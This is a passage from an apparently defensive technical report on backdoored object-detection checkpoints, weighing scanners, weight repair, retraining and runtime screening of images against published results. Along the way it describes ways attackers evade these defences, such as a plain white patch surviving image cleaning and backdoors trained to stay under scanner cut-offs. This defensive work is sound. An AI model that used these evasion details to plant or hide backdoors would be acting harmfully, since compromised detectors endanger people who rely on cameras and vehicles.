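Half the models in TrojAI's detection sets are backdoored, but tampering is presumably much rarer among published checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has been tampered with, and a scanner flags 90% of the tampered checkpoints and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, it would flag 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.9% of the 10,080 flagged checkpoints would have been tampered with.

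The next table repeats the calculation with the published rates, pooled over all the main tests of each scanner.

| Scanner | Tampered files found | Clean files flagged | Share of flagged files that are tampered with | Chance that an unflagged file is tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 0.9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Django | 89.7% | 6% | 1.5% | 1 in 9,100 |
| ODSCAN | 95.35% | 5.88% | 1.6% | 1 in 20,000 |
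| DistScan | 94.4% | 0.5% | 17% | 1 in 18,000 |

In a set that was half backdoored, by contrast, 94% of the files that ODSCAN flagged would be tampered with.

DistScan's 17%, which looks much better, depends on a false-alarm rate measured on only 72 clean models, 18 for each combination of dataset and detector. A scanner that flags none of 18 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only 0.6% of flagged files would be tampered with. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

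The meaning of a scan result also depends on how suspicious the file was beforehand. If a team thinks an anonymous re-upload has a 5% chance of having been tampered with, a flag from ODSCAN raises that to 46%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.3%. A scan is therefore more informative for a doubtful file than for one from an official page with a verified hash.

Running a second scanner on flagged files also helps. If ODSCAN and the scanner in the invented example both flag a file, the chance of tampering rises to about 13%, provided their errors are independent. They may not be, because a natural weak spot in a clean detector could cause both to flag it. Reese and colleagues found that such "natural trojans" are common enough to complicate detection.

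ODSCAN and Django also produce a patch that the team can paste onto new images. The team can then run both the suspect checkpoint and a trusted one of the same design on those images. If the patch fools both, a natural weakness is more likely. If it fools only the suspect checkpoint, the case for a backdoor is stronger, though two clean detectors can also have different weaknesses.

### When to scan, and what a clean result means

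Scanning the checkpoint on download can catch a backdoor before fine-tuning weakens it. The published tests are also most relevant to this stage, because they used models in which the attacker had planted the backdoor directly. COCO's labels are public, so the team can get the few images per class that the scanners need and the class proportions that DistScan needs.

After fine-tuning, a scan could miss a backdoor that still does damage. For example, the misclassification backdoors that Chan and colleagues fine-tuned produced the attacker's class far too rarely to reach ODSCAN's 60% cut-off, but their triggers still caused many errors. DistScan might also find less, because training on clean data gives the detector a new class layer. The team should still scan the finished detector, since some backdoors appear only after fine-tuning. The search is also much smaller then. A helmet detector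 with the classes "helmet", "bare head" and "background" has only six pairs, so a scanner can try them all without a shortlist.

A clean result from ODSCAN or Django is evidence against a small patch that turns one class into another, or into background, with high confidence. It is much weaker evidence against triggers that are large everyday objects or faint patterns across the whole image, and against attacks on every class. DistScan covers some attacks on every class, but nobody has shown that it would detect a backdoor made with very few images, such as the 190 hair dryers in the clean-label attack.

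A clean result is also weaker evidence if the attacker knew about the scanner. Cheng and colleagues trained backdoored models to report the target class with low confidence. ODSCAN still recovered triggers that worked every time, but the models' confidence was between 0.50 and 0.73, below ODSCAN's cut-off of 0.8. Cheng and colleagues consider the attack detectable because clean models' confidence was only 0.002 in that test. But elsewhere in the paper, patches that fooled clean models produced an average confidence of about 0.8, so lowering the cut-off would probably cause more false alarms.

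None of these tests included YOLO11 or YOLO26, so the published detection rates are only a rough guide for checkpoints of either model. A clean scan of such a checkpoint cannot make up for not knowing where it came from.

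## Repairing or replacing suspect weights

A team that suspects a checkpoint can try to repair or replace it. Repair methods change the weights to remove the backdoor while keeping the detector accurate. Most need only the weights and a few hundred clean, labelled images, so a team can use these methods without knowing the trigger. *ODPure* (2026) instead treats each image while the detector runs, without changing the weights.

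| Option | What the team needs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning on clean images | A few hundred labelled images | A short training run |
| Fine-pruning | The same | Removing inactive neurons, then a short training run |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | The same | A short run with about twice the computation per step |
| Detector-specific repair | The same, plus images with the trigger for one method | Up to a few hours on one GPU |
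| Replacement from a trusted checkpoint | A trusted file and the team's own training images | Repeating the team's fine-tuning |
| Training on COCO from scratch | A clean copy of COCO | Days on several GPUs |

### Why a few clean images change so little

Fine-tuning to remove a backdoor usually keeps the same classes and type of image. The model already handles these images well, so its errors are small and training barely changes the weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured this on an image classifier. After they fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training images at the original learning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and most weights in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed.

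The same thing happens with detectors. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) compared several repair methods on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO. They tested the misclassification attack from *BadDet* and the misclassification and disappearance versions of BadDet+, their own attack, which adds the training penalty. Each repair used about 5% of the clean training data (500 images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for the Mapillary traffic signs), and they repeated the tests with five random selections of that data.

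After plain fine-tuning, the median attack success rate was still 94.5% on VOC and 72.2% on traffic signs. The median mAP on clean sign images rose by about 5%, so a team that checked only accuracy would have thought the extra training had gone well.

### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* adds a pruning step before fine-tuning. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stop when accuracy on clean images falls by a set amount. Fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy.

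Pruning is meant to remove the inactive backdoor neurons that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unchanged. In the paper's three pruning tests, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender without the trigger cannot measure that drop and must use clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

One test used a Faster R-CNN that misread US traffic signs with a Post-it note on them. Fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate from 99.1% to 92.1%, while fine-pruning lowered it to 28.8%. Accuracy on clean signs rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Against the paper's own attack, which hides the backdoor in shared neurons, fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 36.6%.

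These 2018 results did not carry over to newer attacks and detectors. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, fine-pruning left a median ASR of 94.7% on VOC and 74.7% on traffic signs, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. The ASR fell below 50% only after they pruned more than 50% of YOLOv5, 60% of DINO or 70% of FCOS, and by then clean accuracy had dropped severely. The TDR did not improve, so the detectors were failing in general rather than recovering the correct classes. For disappearance attacks, more pruning raised the ASR, presumably because a damaged detector misses more objects with or without a backdoor.

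Transformer detectors such as DINO pose an additional problem because pruning methods mostly assume a convolutional network, in which each layer has separate filters that a defender can rank and remove. Attention layers combine information from different parts of the image using weights they recalculate for each input. They have no obvious equivalent of a filter that stays inactive on clean images, and Dunnett and colleagues describe how to prune them effectively as an open question. But this difference cannot fully explain why fine-pruning failed, because it also failed on FCOS and YOLOv5, which are convolutional. Their backdoors may share neurons with normal detection, as *Detector Collapse* suggested for its own attack.

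### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, tries to shrink them. At each training step, it first shifts the weights temporarily in the direction that increases the error on clean images. It then calculates the gradient at this worse position and uses it to update the original weights. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, the temporary shift is

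shift = ρ × w²g / ‖wg‖

where ρ sets the overall size and ‖wg‖ is the length of the vector containing *w* × *g* for every weight. Because of the w², a weight of 2 moves 16 times as far as a weight of 0.5 with the same gradient. A network that depends on a few large weights does badly after such a shift, so training spreads the work more evenly.

On a classifier for small images, FT-SAM reduced the average success rate of ten backdoor attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%. Plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8% and fine-pruning to 21.7%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

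FT-SAM did far less for detectors. Dunnett and colleagues found a median ASR of 94.8% on VOC and 65.3% on traffic signs after FT-SAM. In their earlier BadDet+ tests, FT-SAM, like plain fine-tuning, usually left the disappearance attack with an ASR above 40%. Of the misclassification attacks, only the one from *BadDet* on FCOS stopped being a serious threat after FT-SAM.

One reason may be that background boxes dominate a detector's loss, which dilutes a repair just as it dilutes poisoned data. FT-SAM is also limited because its formula gives a temporary shift of zero to any weight that has no gradient on clean images. Training can reach such a weight only indirectly, when shifts elsewhere in the network activate its neuron.

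### Resetting part of a Faster R-CNN

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) proposes a repair for two-stage detectors called module inconsistency analysis. If a backdoor mainly affects either the region proposal network or the head, the trigger should make their outputs disagree. For example, the proposal network may find a person whom the head classifies as background.

For each proposal, the method takes the difference between the two modules' scores, ignores small differences and averages the rest. In tests on four detectors, the average was 0.46 to 0.55 for clean models and 0.61 to 0.72 for backdoored ones, so a cut-off of 0.58 separated them. The defender then resets the module with the strongest inconsistency to random weights and fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images, with random flips and colour changes.

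The tests used COCO and a version of Luo and colleagues' disappearance attack with a white patch. The table gives mAP on images with and without the trigger.

| Detector | Trigger: backdoored | Trigger: fine-tuned | Trigger: reset | Clean: backdoored | Clean: fine-tuned | Clean: reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
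| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 | 16.4 | 30.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a 90% improvement in backdoor removal over fine-tuning, which seems to mean mAP on triggered images nearly doubled. It also reports an accuracy loss of less than 4%, but clean mAP fell 5 to 8 points from the backdoored detector's level.

The "reset" scores are also suspicious because, for every detector, they are identical with and without the trigger, including the separate scores for small, medium and large objects. Pasting a patch onto every object should change at least a few detections. For example, Luo and colleagues' detector without a backdoor lost about two points of mAP when they added their patch. One set of scores may be a copy of the other, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

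Dunnett and colleagues describe the method's data requirements differently in two later papers. In January 2026 they wrote that it uses only clean data, but in May they wrote that it also needs backdoor data. The May description is correct, because the algorithm that calculates the inconsistency scores takes images with the trigger as input. The repair uses those scores to choose which module to reset, and only the final fine-tuning uses clean images alone. The confusion probably arose because Zhang describes the defender as having a small clean dataset.

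The method is hard to use on a downloaded checkpoint because a team rarely has the trigger. A team could try a patch recovered by a scanner such as ODSCAN, or reset each module in turn, but Zhang tested neither. The method also does not apply directly to YOLO, FCOS or DETR, which have no separate region proposal network.

### Imitating a backdoor on one object

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the detector on a substitute for the unknown trigger. The defender searches for a faint pattern that makes the detector fail on a clean image, then trains the detector to give the right answer despite the pattern. A backdoored network has a shortcut from the trigger to the wrong answer, so a search for patterns that fool it is likely to find some that use the same shortcut. Researchers first used this approach on image classifiers.

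The version by Dunnett and colleagues works on one object at a time:

1. Run the detector on a clean image and keep the objects that it already detects correctly. Pick one at random, giving confident detections a higher chance.
2. Search for a pattern inside that object's box that makes the detector either report a wrong class or miss the object. The search takes 30 small steps and changes no colour value by more than about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
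3. Train the detector on both the clean and the altered image, with an extra loss for the boxes that belong to the chosen object.

The search has to cover both kinds of failure because the defender does not know what the attacker wanted. For each box, let s_true be the score for the correct class, s_wrong the highest score for any other class, and s_max the highest score overall. The detector reports a class when its score exceeds a threshold τ. The search tries to reduce two losses:

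misclassification loss = softplus(τ − s_wrong)

disappearance loss = softplus(s_max − τ)

Here softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which increases smoothly with x. The first loss falls as a wrong class's score rises towards and past the threshold, and the second falls as every class's score drops below it. An extra term favours patterns that raise the score of one wrong class instead of several, since a misclassification backdoor normally has one target.

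The search combines the two losses and gives more weight to the smaller one, on the assumption that a backdoored detector fails more easily in the way its attacker intended. This preference is weak because scores lie between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, neither weight can exceed about 62%, so the search always optimizes for both kinds of failure.

The repair loss then pushes in the opposite direction:

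repair loss = softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_wrong − τ)

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the pattern gives a stop sign scores of 0.2 for "stop sign" and 0.6 for "speed limit". The repair loss is 0.85 + 0.74, or about 1.60. If training changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to 1.07. Without the second term, the detector could restore "stop sign" while still reporting "speed limit".

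The full training loss is

total = ordinary loss on the clean image + ordinary loss on the altered image + λ × average repair loss

with λ set to 0.01 for YOLOv5 and 0.1 for FCOS and DINO. Only the detection head changes. Dunnett and colleagues kept the backbone frozen because training it gave worse results, especially on YOLOv5.

### How well adversarial fine-tuning worked

The next table gives medians across all three detectors. "mAP kept" is clean mAP after the repair as a share of clean mAP before it. The simpler version uses the same repair loss but picks objects at random and searches for any pattern that increases the classification error.

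| Method | VOC: mAP kept | VOC: ASR | VOC: TDR | Signs: mAP kept | Signs: ASR | Signs: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 98.1% | 94.5% | 9.8% | 105.3% | 72.2% | 35.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 97.2% | 94.7% | 9.2% | 106.6% | 74.7% | 34.8% |
| FT-SAM | 99.5% | 94.8% | 15.6% | 93.1% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, simpler version | 98.2% | 23.9% | 63.0% | 99.4% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
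| Adversarial fine-tuning, full version | 90.0% | 16.3% | 67.6% | 90.5% | 3.7% | 86.1% |

The improvement over the older methods is large. The full version had the lowest ASR but reduced the detector's clean mAP by about a tenth. For traffic signs, many teams would probably prefer the simpler version, which reduced mAP by less than 1% and recovered the correct class more often.

The combined ASR hides a weaker result for disappearance attacks, because two of the three attacks were misclassification attacks. The table shows the two attack types separately for the full version, with and without the repair loss.

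| Dataset | Attack | ASR without repair loss | ASR with repair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Misclassification | 64.9% | 12.6% |
| VOC | Disappearance | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Traffic signs | Misclassification | 23.9% | 1.4% |
| Traffic signs | Disappearance | 13.8% | 25.1% |

After the full repair, the detector still missed more than a third of the triggered objects on VOC and a quarter of the triggered signs. Some of these are probably ordinary misses, since the test counts any undetected object as a success for the attacker. The repair loss greatly reduced misclassification but made disappearance worse on traffic signs. A defender who knew that the backdoor hid objects could leave out that loss, but defenders normally don't know this.

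The method also worked with less data. The median ASR was 26.9% with about 125 VOC images and 10.8% with 25 sign images, both far below the older methods' results with four times as many images.

Dunnett and colleagues used 1,000 clean COCO images, less than 1% of the training set, to repair FCOS and DINO detectors containing BadDet+ backdoors. The median attack success rate stayed below 33%, somewhat higher than on VOC. They suspect that less accurate detectors are harder to repair because the search finds ordinary weaknesses instead of the backdoor.

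Nearly all the computing time goes into searching for patterns. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, a batch of eight images took 2.0 seconds for YOLOv5, 2.3 for FCOS and 4.9 for DINO. At that speed, 30 passes through 500 images would take about two and a half hours with DINO.

### Where the repair falls short

The method's biggest gap is object generation, an attack that Dunnett and colleagues explicitly exclude. The search alters only the inside of real objects' boxes, so the detector never learns to ignore a trigger on an empty road. This attack is also the most likely to survive a user's ordinary fine-tuning. The method does not cover global misclassification either.

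The repair is only partly effective even against the attacks it covers. On VOC, a typical repaired detector still failed to report the correct class for about a third of the objects with a misclassification trigger, and some runs did much worse.

The settings are also hard to choose. Dunnett and colleagues picked the size of the pattern and the weight of the repair loss by measuring the ASR, which requires the trigger. The best settings also differed between detectors. FCOS and YOLOv5 did better when the search always attacked the original weights, while DINO did better when the search attacked the latest weights. A team with a YOLO26 checkpoint would have to guess the settings, or plant a backdoor in a clean copy and tune the method on that.

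Dunnett and colleagues also did not test a detector that had been adapted to a new task. In each test, the repair images came from the dataset the detector was trained on, with the same classes. In the closest test, they ran repaired traffic sign detectors on photographs of real signs with physical triggers, which changed the images but not the task. The median TDR was similar to that in the digital tests, though individual results varied more.

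The helmet team from earlier could therefore repair either the COCO checkpoint before fine-tuning or the finished helmet detector. Repairing the checkpoint is closer to the published tests, and COCO's labels are public. But the repair changes only the head, and the software then replaces the head's class layer, so part of the repair might be lost while the frozen backbone still responds to the trigger. Repairing the finished detector avoids this, but fine-tuning may already have turned the original attack into errors that the search does not simulate. An experiment would have to compare the two options.

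After any of these repairs, the team also has no direct way to measure the remaining ASR. If a scanner has recovered a patch that fools the suspect checkpoint, the team can test it on the repaired detector. It would be informative if the patch still worked, but a pass would show only that the detector now resists that patch.

### Starting again from a trusted checkpoint

For a team that still has its training images, replacing the weights may take less work than repairing them. The helmet team would download a different COCO checkpoint with a verified origin and repeat its fine-tuning run. This would require no new labels and would avoid the accuracy loss from repair and the doubts about what the repair left behind. If the publisher's official file is sound and only a re-uploaded copy is suspect, the team can keep the same detector design.

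The new checkpoint should not share the suspect part, such as an ImageNet backbone that several publishers use. The team should also avoid using the old detector to label images for the new one, because a detector that misses people wearing a certain shirt would pass on those mistakes.

Repair makes more sense when no replacement exists, for example when a supplier trained the detector on private images and will not share them.

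### Training without pretrained weights

A team that trusts no published checkpoint can train its own detector on COCO. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) showed in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that a good detector doesn't need a pretrained backbone if it is trained long enough, contrary to what many researchers thought at the time. They trained Mask R-CNN, a Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, from random weights and from ImageNet weights, with the same settings.

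With a ResNet-50 backbone and the usual schedule of about 24 passes through COCO, the detector that started from random weights scored 36.8 mAP, compared with 40.3 for the one that started from pretrained weights. After about 72 passes, it had caught up, with 41.3 compared with 41.1. With the larger ResNet-101, the long schedule gave 42.7 from random weights and 42.2 from pretrained weights.

Training from scratch on COCO took about three times as long as starting from ImageNet weights. This comparison leaves out the time somebody else had already spent training the ImageNet weights. Training from scratch also required a suitable form of normalization, the step that keeps the signals inside a network at a stable scale. The standard form works poorly with the small batches that detectors use, and a pretrained model avoids the problem by reusing stored normalization values.

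The next table shows how the results depend on the amount of data. The VOC scores use an easier measure and are not comparable with the others.

| Training images | mAP from random weights | mAP from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| VOC, about 15,000 | 77.6 | 82.7 |

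Detectors that started from random weights were competitive when trained on 10,000 COCO images but not on 3,500. They also fell short on VOC despite its having more images, possibly because it has fewer objects per image and fewer classes. The helmet team's 2,000 photographs would almost certainly be too few, so the team would have to train on COCO from scratch first and then fine-tune on its own images.

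He et al. compared random weights with an ImageNet backbone, not with a complete COCO checkpoint. For a small dataset of everyday objects, a COCO checkpoint would probably have an even larger advantage over random weights, because its head has also been trained to find objects.

Training from random weights has since become normal for some detectors, including YOLOv7 in 2022, whose developers trained it only on COCO images. It is much less common for small datasets. Dunnett and colleagues started their 2026 traffic sign experiments from COCO weights wherever these were available. Expectations of accuracy have also risen. The published DINO checkpoint they tested scored 50.4 mAP on COCO, about eight points more than the ResNet-101 detector that He and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018. The 2018 experiments included no transformer detectors, so they do not show how long DINO would need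 to reach 50.4 mAP from random weights.

Training a replacement takes far more computing than a repair. The DETR training run described earlier used 1,152 GPU-hours, even though it started from an ImageNet backbone. A team with a backbone it trusts can save much of the time that training from scratch takes. In He and colleagues' tests, a detector that started from ImageNet weights needed only the short schedule to come within a point of its best score.

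Training from scratch removes any backdoor that exists only in the old weights, but an altered copy of COCO could reintroduce it, so the team should check its copy against an independent one before training.

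## Screening images while the detector runs

Sometimes a team has to keep using a detector that it can neither verify as free of backdoors nor replace, for instance because a supplier runs the model and returns only the boxes. The team can still check each incoming image for signs of a trigger. This screening examines the actual image an attacker uses, whereas testing the weights alone requires guessing what a trigger might look like. Because screening has to run on every image, the amount of computation and the false alarm rate matter much more than in a single scan of the model.

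### Detector Cleanse

Chan and colleagues proposed a defence called Detector Cleanse in the 2022 paper that defined the four attack goals. It relies on a trigger's tendency to dominate whatever surrounds it. Blending part of a dog into a picture of a person lowers a clean detector's confidence in the "person" box, but if a trigger caused the box, the confidence usually stays just as high.

The user first collects 100 small crops of ordinary objects. For each box in the detector's output, the method blends every crop into the box in turn, runs the detector again and calculates the entropy of the class probabilities:

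H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. With natural logarithms, a box that is 98% "person" and 2% "dog" has an entropy of 0.10. A split of 80% to 20% gives 0.50, and three classes at 40%, 30% and 30% give 1.09.

The method averages each box's entropy over the 100 blends and flags the image if any box's average falls outside a normal range. Chan and colleagues set this range using clean crops only. It ran from 0.21 to 0.81, which is 0.51 plus or minus 0.3, or about two standard deviations. An average of 0.10 would mean the predictions were suspiciously stable and suggest a generated or misclassified object. An average of 1.09 could indicate a disappearance attack, because the trigger weakens the correct class and spreads the probability more evenly.

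They tested the method on a Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 poisoned images from PASCAL VOC.

| Attack | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 91.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 88.6% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Object disappearance | 87.3% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

The three figures in each row add up to 100%, which suggests that each is a share of all 1,000 images. If so, the true error rates are twice those reported, and the method flagged 9.8% of the clean images in the generation test. But the paper defines the false-alarm rate as a share of clean images only, and a cut-off at two standard deviations should produce a rate near 5%, as reported. The true rate could therefore be about 5% or about 10%.

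### STRIP for detectors

STRIP, an older defence for image classifiers, overlays the input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Chan and colleagues adapted it to detectors by averaging the entropy over all the boxes in an image. When they set it to flag 5% of clean images, it missed at least 30% of the poisoned ones for each of the four attacks. This is probably because one abnormal box has little effect on the average when there are several normal ones.

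*FIGhost* (2025) tested STRIP against a backdoor that responds to fluorescent ink on traffic signs. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 98.1% on Faster R-CNN and from 96.2% to 92.3% on YOLO11. The paper attributes the small drop to the ink being on the central part of the sign instead of in a corner of the image.

### TRACE

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, introduced TRACE, which changes the scene around an object instead of the object itself. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed resetting part of a Faster R-CNN.) Like Detector Cleanse, TRACE needs only the detector's output.

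One half of TRACE looks for false objects. It faintly blends 30 backgrounds over the image and records how much the confidence of each box varies. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real car changes when the road behind it starts to look like a forest. Their confidence in a false object produced by a trigger stays nearly the same.

Stop signs are a problem because their standard shape and colour make them almost as stable as a trigger. TRACE therefore compares each suspiciously stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two look alike.

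The other half looks for missing objects, which have no box to measure. TRACE pastes small pictures of a stop sign at random places in the image and repeats this 50 times. It uses stop signs because the detector finds them almost everywhere in a clean image. Near a disappearance trigger, the detector's confidence in the signs drops sharply. If a sign completely covers the trigger, the detector does find it, and the hidden object may reappear too.

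The next table gives average results on COCO for seven attacks. F1 combines the share of flagged images that contain a trigger with the share of triggered images that the method flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | TRACE: F1 | TRACE: AUC | Detector Cleanse: F1 | Detector Cleanse: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.665 | 0.657 |
| DETR | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.662 | 0.635 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.633 |

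Detector Cleanse did poorly here, since flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.667 if half of the test images contained a trigger. It did much worse than Chan and colleagues reported, although Zhang and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original paper. STRIP had an AUC of about 0.53 on DETR and 0.55 on Faster R-CNN, barely better than guessing.

TRACE is clearly better than both on average, but it is weaker against some attacks. Against object generation, the attack most likely to survive fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.91 on YOLOv5 but only 0.77 on Faster R-CNN. It also had trouble with backdoors that use no special pattern and are triggered by two ordinary things appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. Its AUC against these was 0.82 on YOLOv5 and 0.75 on Faster R-CNN.

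Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the backdoor to vary as much as an ordinary object does. They conclude that the defence holds up because evading it weakens the attack, but many attackers would accept the weakening they report for disappearance attacks. At one setting, TRACE's AUC fell to 0.58 while the attack still worked 75.2% of the time.

The main practical objection is the added computing time. With 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs, TRACE needs about 80 extra runs of the detector per image. In their May 2026 paper on repair, Dunnett and colleagues argue that doing both searches on every input would take too much computation to be practical, even if the method caught every attack. Zhang and colleagues themselves list the added time as a limitation. Detector Cleanse can be even slower because it blends 100 crops into each box. If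 every blend needs its own run, an image with seven objects takes 700 runs.

It is also unclear how TRACE would do against the strongest known attacks, because Dunnett and colleagues left it out of their tests of BadDet+.

### Using the boxes before duplicate removal

Examining a detector's raw boxes requires no extra runs. DistScan, the scanner by Wang and colleagues, uses these boxes to judge the detector as a whole from a set of clean images, but it cannot tell whether a particular frame contains a trigger.

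DistScan would also be hard to turn into a live test. It compares the predicted classes with those in the training data, but a motorway camera records mostly cars whether or not the detector has a backdoor. A single frame also contains too few objects for a reliable comparison.

In published tests, DistScan's accuracy on Faster R-CNN depended heavily on the choice of images. On COCO, it classified 95.4% of the Faster R-CNN models correctly when Wang and colleagues used cropped pictures of single objects. With randomly chosen full images, which are closer to what a camera supplies, accuracy fell to 68.5%, when guessing would give 50%. Raising the minimum confidence for counting a box from 0.0005 to 0.001 similarly lowered accuracy, to 67.6%. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive to both choices.

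DistScan could still make live screening more selective. Wang and colleagues found that generation and misclassification backdoors make the target class more common among the raw boxes, while disappearance backdoors make the hidden class rarer. If a scan shows far too many "person" predictions, the team could screen only frames in which a new person appears. DistScan needs the raw boxes, which a hosted service may not provide.

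### One hour of video

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. The table applies the published error rates from Detector Cleanse's object generation test to this hourly total, assuming they are accurate.

| Half-width of the normal range | Missed attacks | False alarms | Clean frames flagged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 10,600 |
| 0.30 | 4.1% | 4.9% | 5,300 |
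| 0.35 | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2,600 |

If an attacker's sticker is in view for ten seconds of that hour, it appears in 300 frames. At the middle setting, the method flags about 288 of them and about 5,300 clean frames, so only about 5% of the flagged frames contain the sticker. If the published rates are shares of all 1,000 images, the number of false alarms doubles to about 10,600.

TRACE might not do better. If half the test images contained a trigger, and false alarms were as common as missed attacks, its F1 of 0.877 on YOLOv5 would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 12%, or 13,000 frames an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

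Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so false alarms come in bursts, and 5,300 flagged frames might represent only a few hundred separate incidents. The team could also wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. That would leave about 13 false alarms an hour if errors were independent, but whatever confuses the method in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

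Checking one frame a second instead of 30 cuts false alarms to about 176 an hour and TRACE's extra runs from 2,400 a second to 80. A sticker in view for ten seconds would still appear in ten of the checked frames. That rate could suit a warehouse camera, but a car may need to react within a fraction of a second.

To limit false alarms to one a day at the full frame rate, a method could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2.6 million clean frames. Published tests use far too few images to show that a method meets this limit. Even a method that flagged none of 500 clean images could have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 650 frames an hour.

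### What a system can do with an alarm

The simplest response is to discard the flagged frame. Losing one frame in 30 hardly matters, but a real trigger may cause an alarm in every frame for as long as it is visible. Discarding all of those frames would leave the system with no images to process, so an attacker who only wanted to disable the camera would succeed.

A car could respond to an alarm by slowing down or handing control to the driver, but it could not do this 5,300 times an hour. In a security system, a guard could look at the image if the system groups alarms into incidents and there are few enough incidents to check.

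Another option is to clean the image and run the detector again. *ODPure* makes 45 damaged copies of the image by applying 15 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. An image-restoration model repairs each copy, and the detector runs on all of them. The method then groups nearby boxes of the same class and keeps only groups of about ten or more. The detector tends to find real objects despite most kinds of damage, while a trigger often stops working in many of the copies.

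The paper tested this on COCO with the chessboard pattern from *BadDet* and with a plain white patch, intended as a harder case. Before cleaning, the attack success rate was above 80% in every test.

| Attack | Detector | ASR after cleaning, chessboard | ASR after cleaning, white patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | YOLOv5 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Object generation | Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 51.2% |
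| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 1.5% | 62.3% |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 16.3% | 70.9% |
| Object disappearance | YOLOv5 | 25.4% | 56.4% |
| Object disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 28.0% | 38.5% |

Blur and noise barely change a plain white patch, and the restoration model may then treat it as part of the scene, so an attacker could defeat much of the defence with a piece of blank paper. A more realistic sticker, a picture of a Poké Ball, had an intermediate attack success rate of 12% to 35% after cleaning.

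Cleaning takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, nearly all of it for the restoration. The 5,300 frames flagged in an hour would take 22 hours to clean, so the method is more useful for checking recorded images than for driving a car. Faster cleaning methods may achieve very little. *BadFusion* (2024) tried adding noise or compressing the image as a JPEG, and its backdoor still worked about 95% of the time.

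Flagged images can also help the team find the trigger. Detector Cleanse identifies the box that caused the alarm, so the team can cut out that area, paste it onto other images and see whether it causes the same error. If it does, the team has probably found the trigger and can use it to measure how well a repair worked, which is normally impossible without the trigger.

### Successive frames and other sensors

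Many video systems smooth their output by ignoring a box that appears in only one frame and keeping one that briefly disappears. This removes momentary mistakes, but a backdoor can cause the same mistake for as long as the trigger is visible. For example, the mug trigger that Liu and colleagues used against DETR worked at almost any position in the image and from several viewing angles.

Comparing frames should help more when the trigger starts or stops working while the object is in view. After the detector was fine-tuned, the blue T-shirt described earlier always hid its wearer close to the camera but often failed further away. A program that tracks people between frames could flag a person who walks towards the camera and disappears from the detections in the middle of the picture. People also disappear behind pillars and parked cars, so this too would cause false alarms. If the trigger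 works from the moment the person comes into view, the detector never reports them, so the program has nothing to track.

A second type of sensor, such as lidar or radar, can provide more independent evidence. A printed pattern does not change the distances these sensors measure, so if they detect an obstacle on the road with no matching camera box, that is a reason to slow down. The same check can expose a false "person" box on an empty road. It does little against a misclassified road sign, because the sign is there and only the detector's label for it is wrong.

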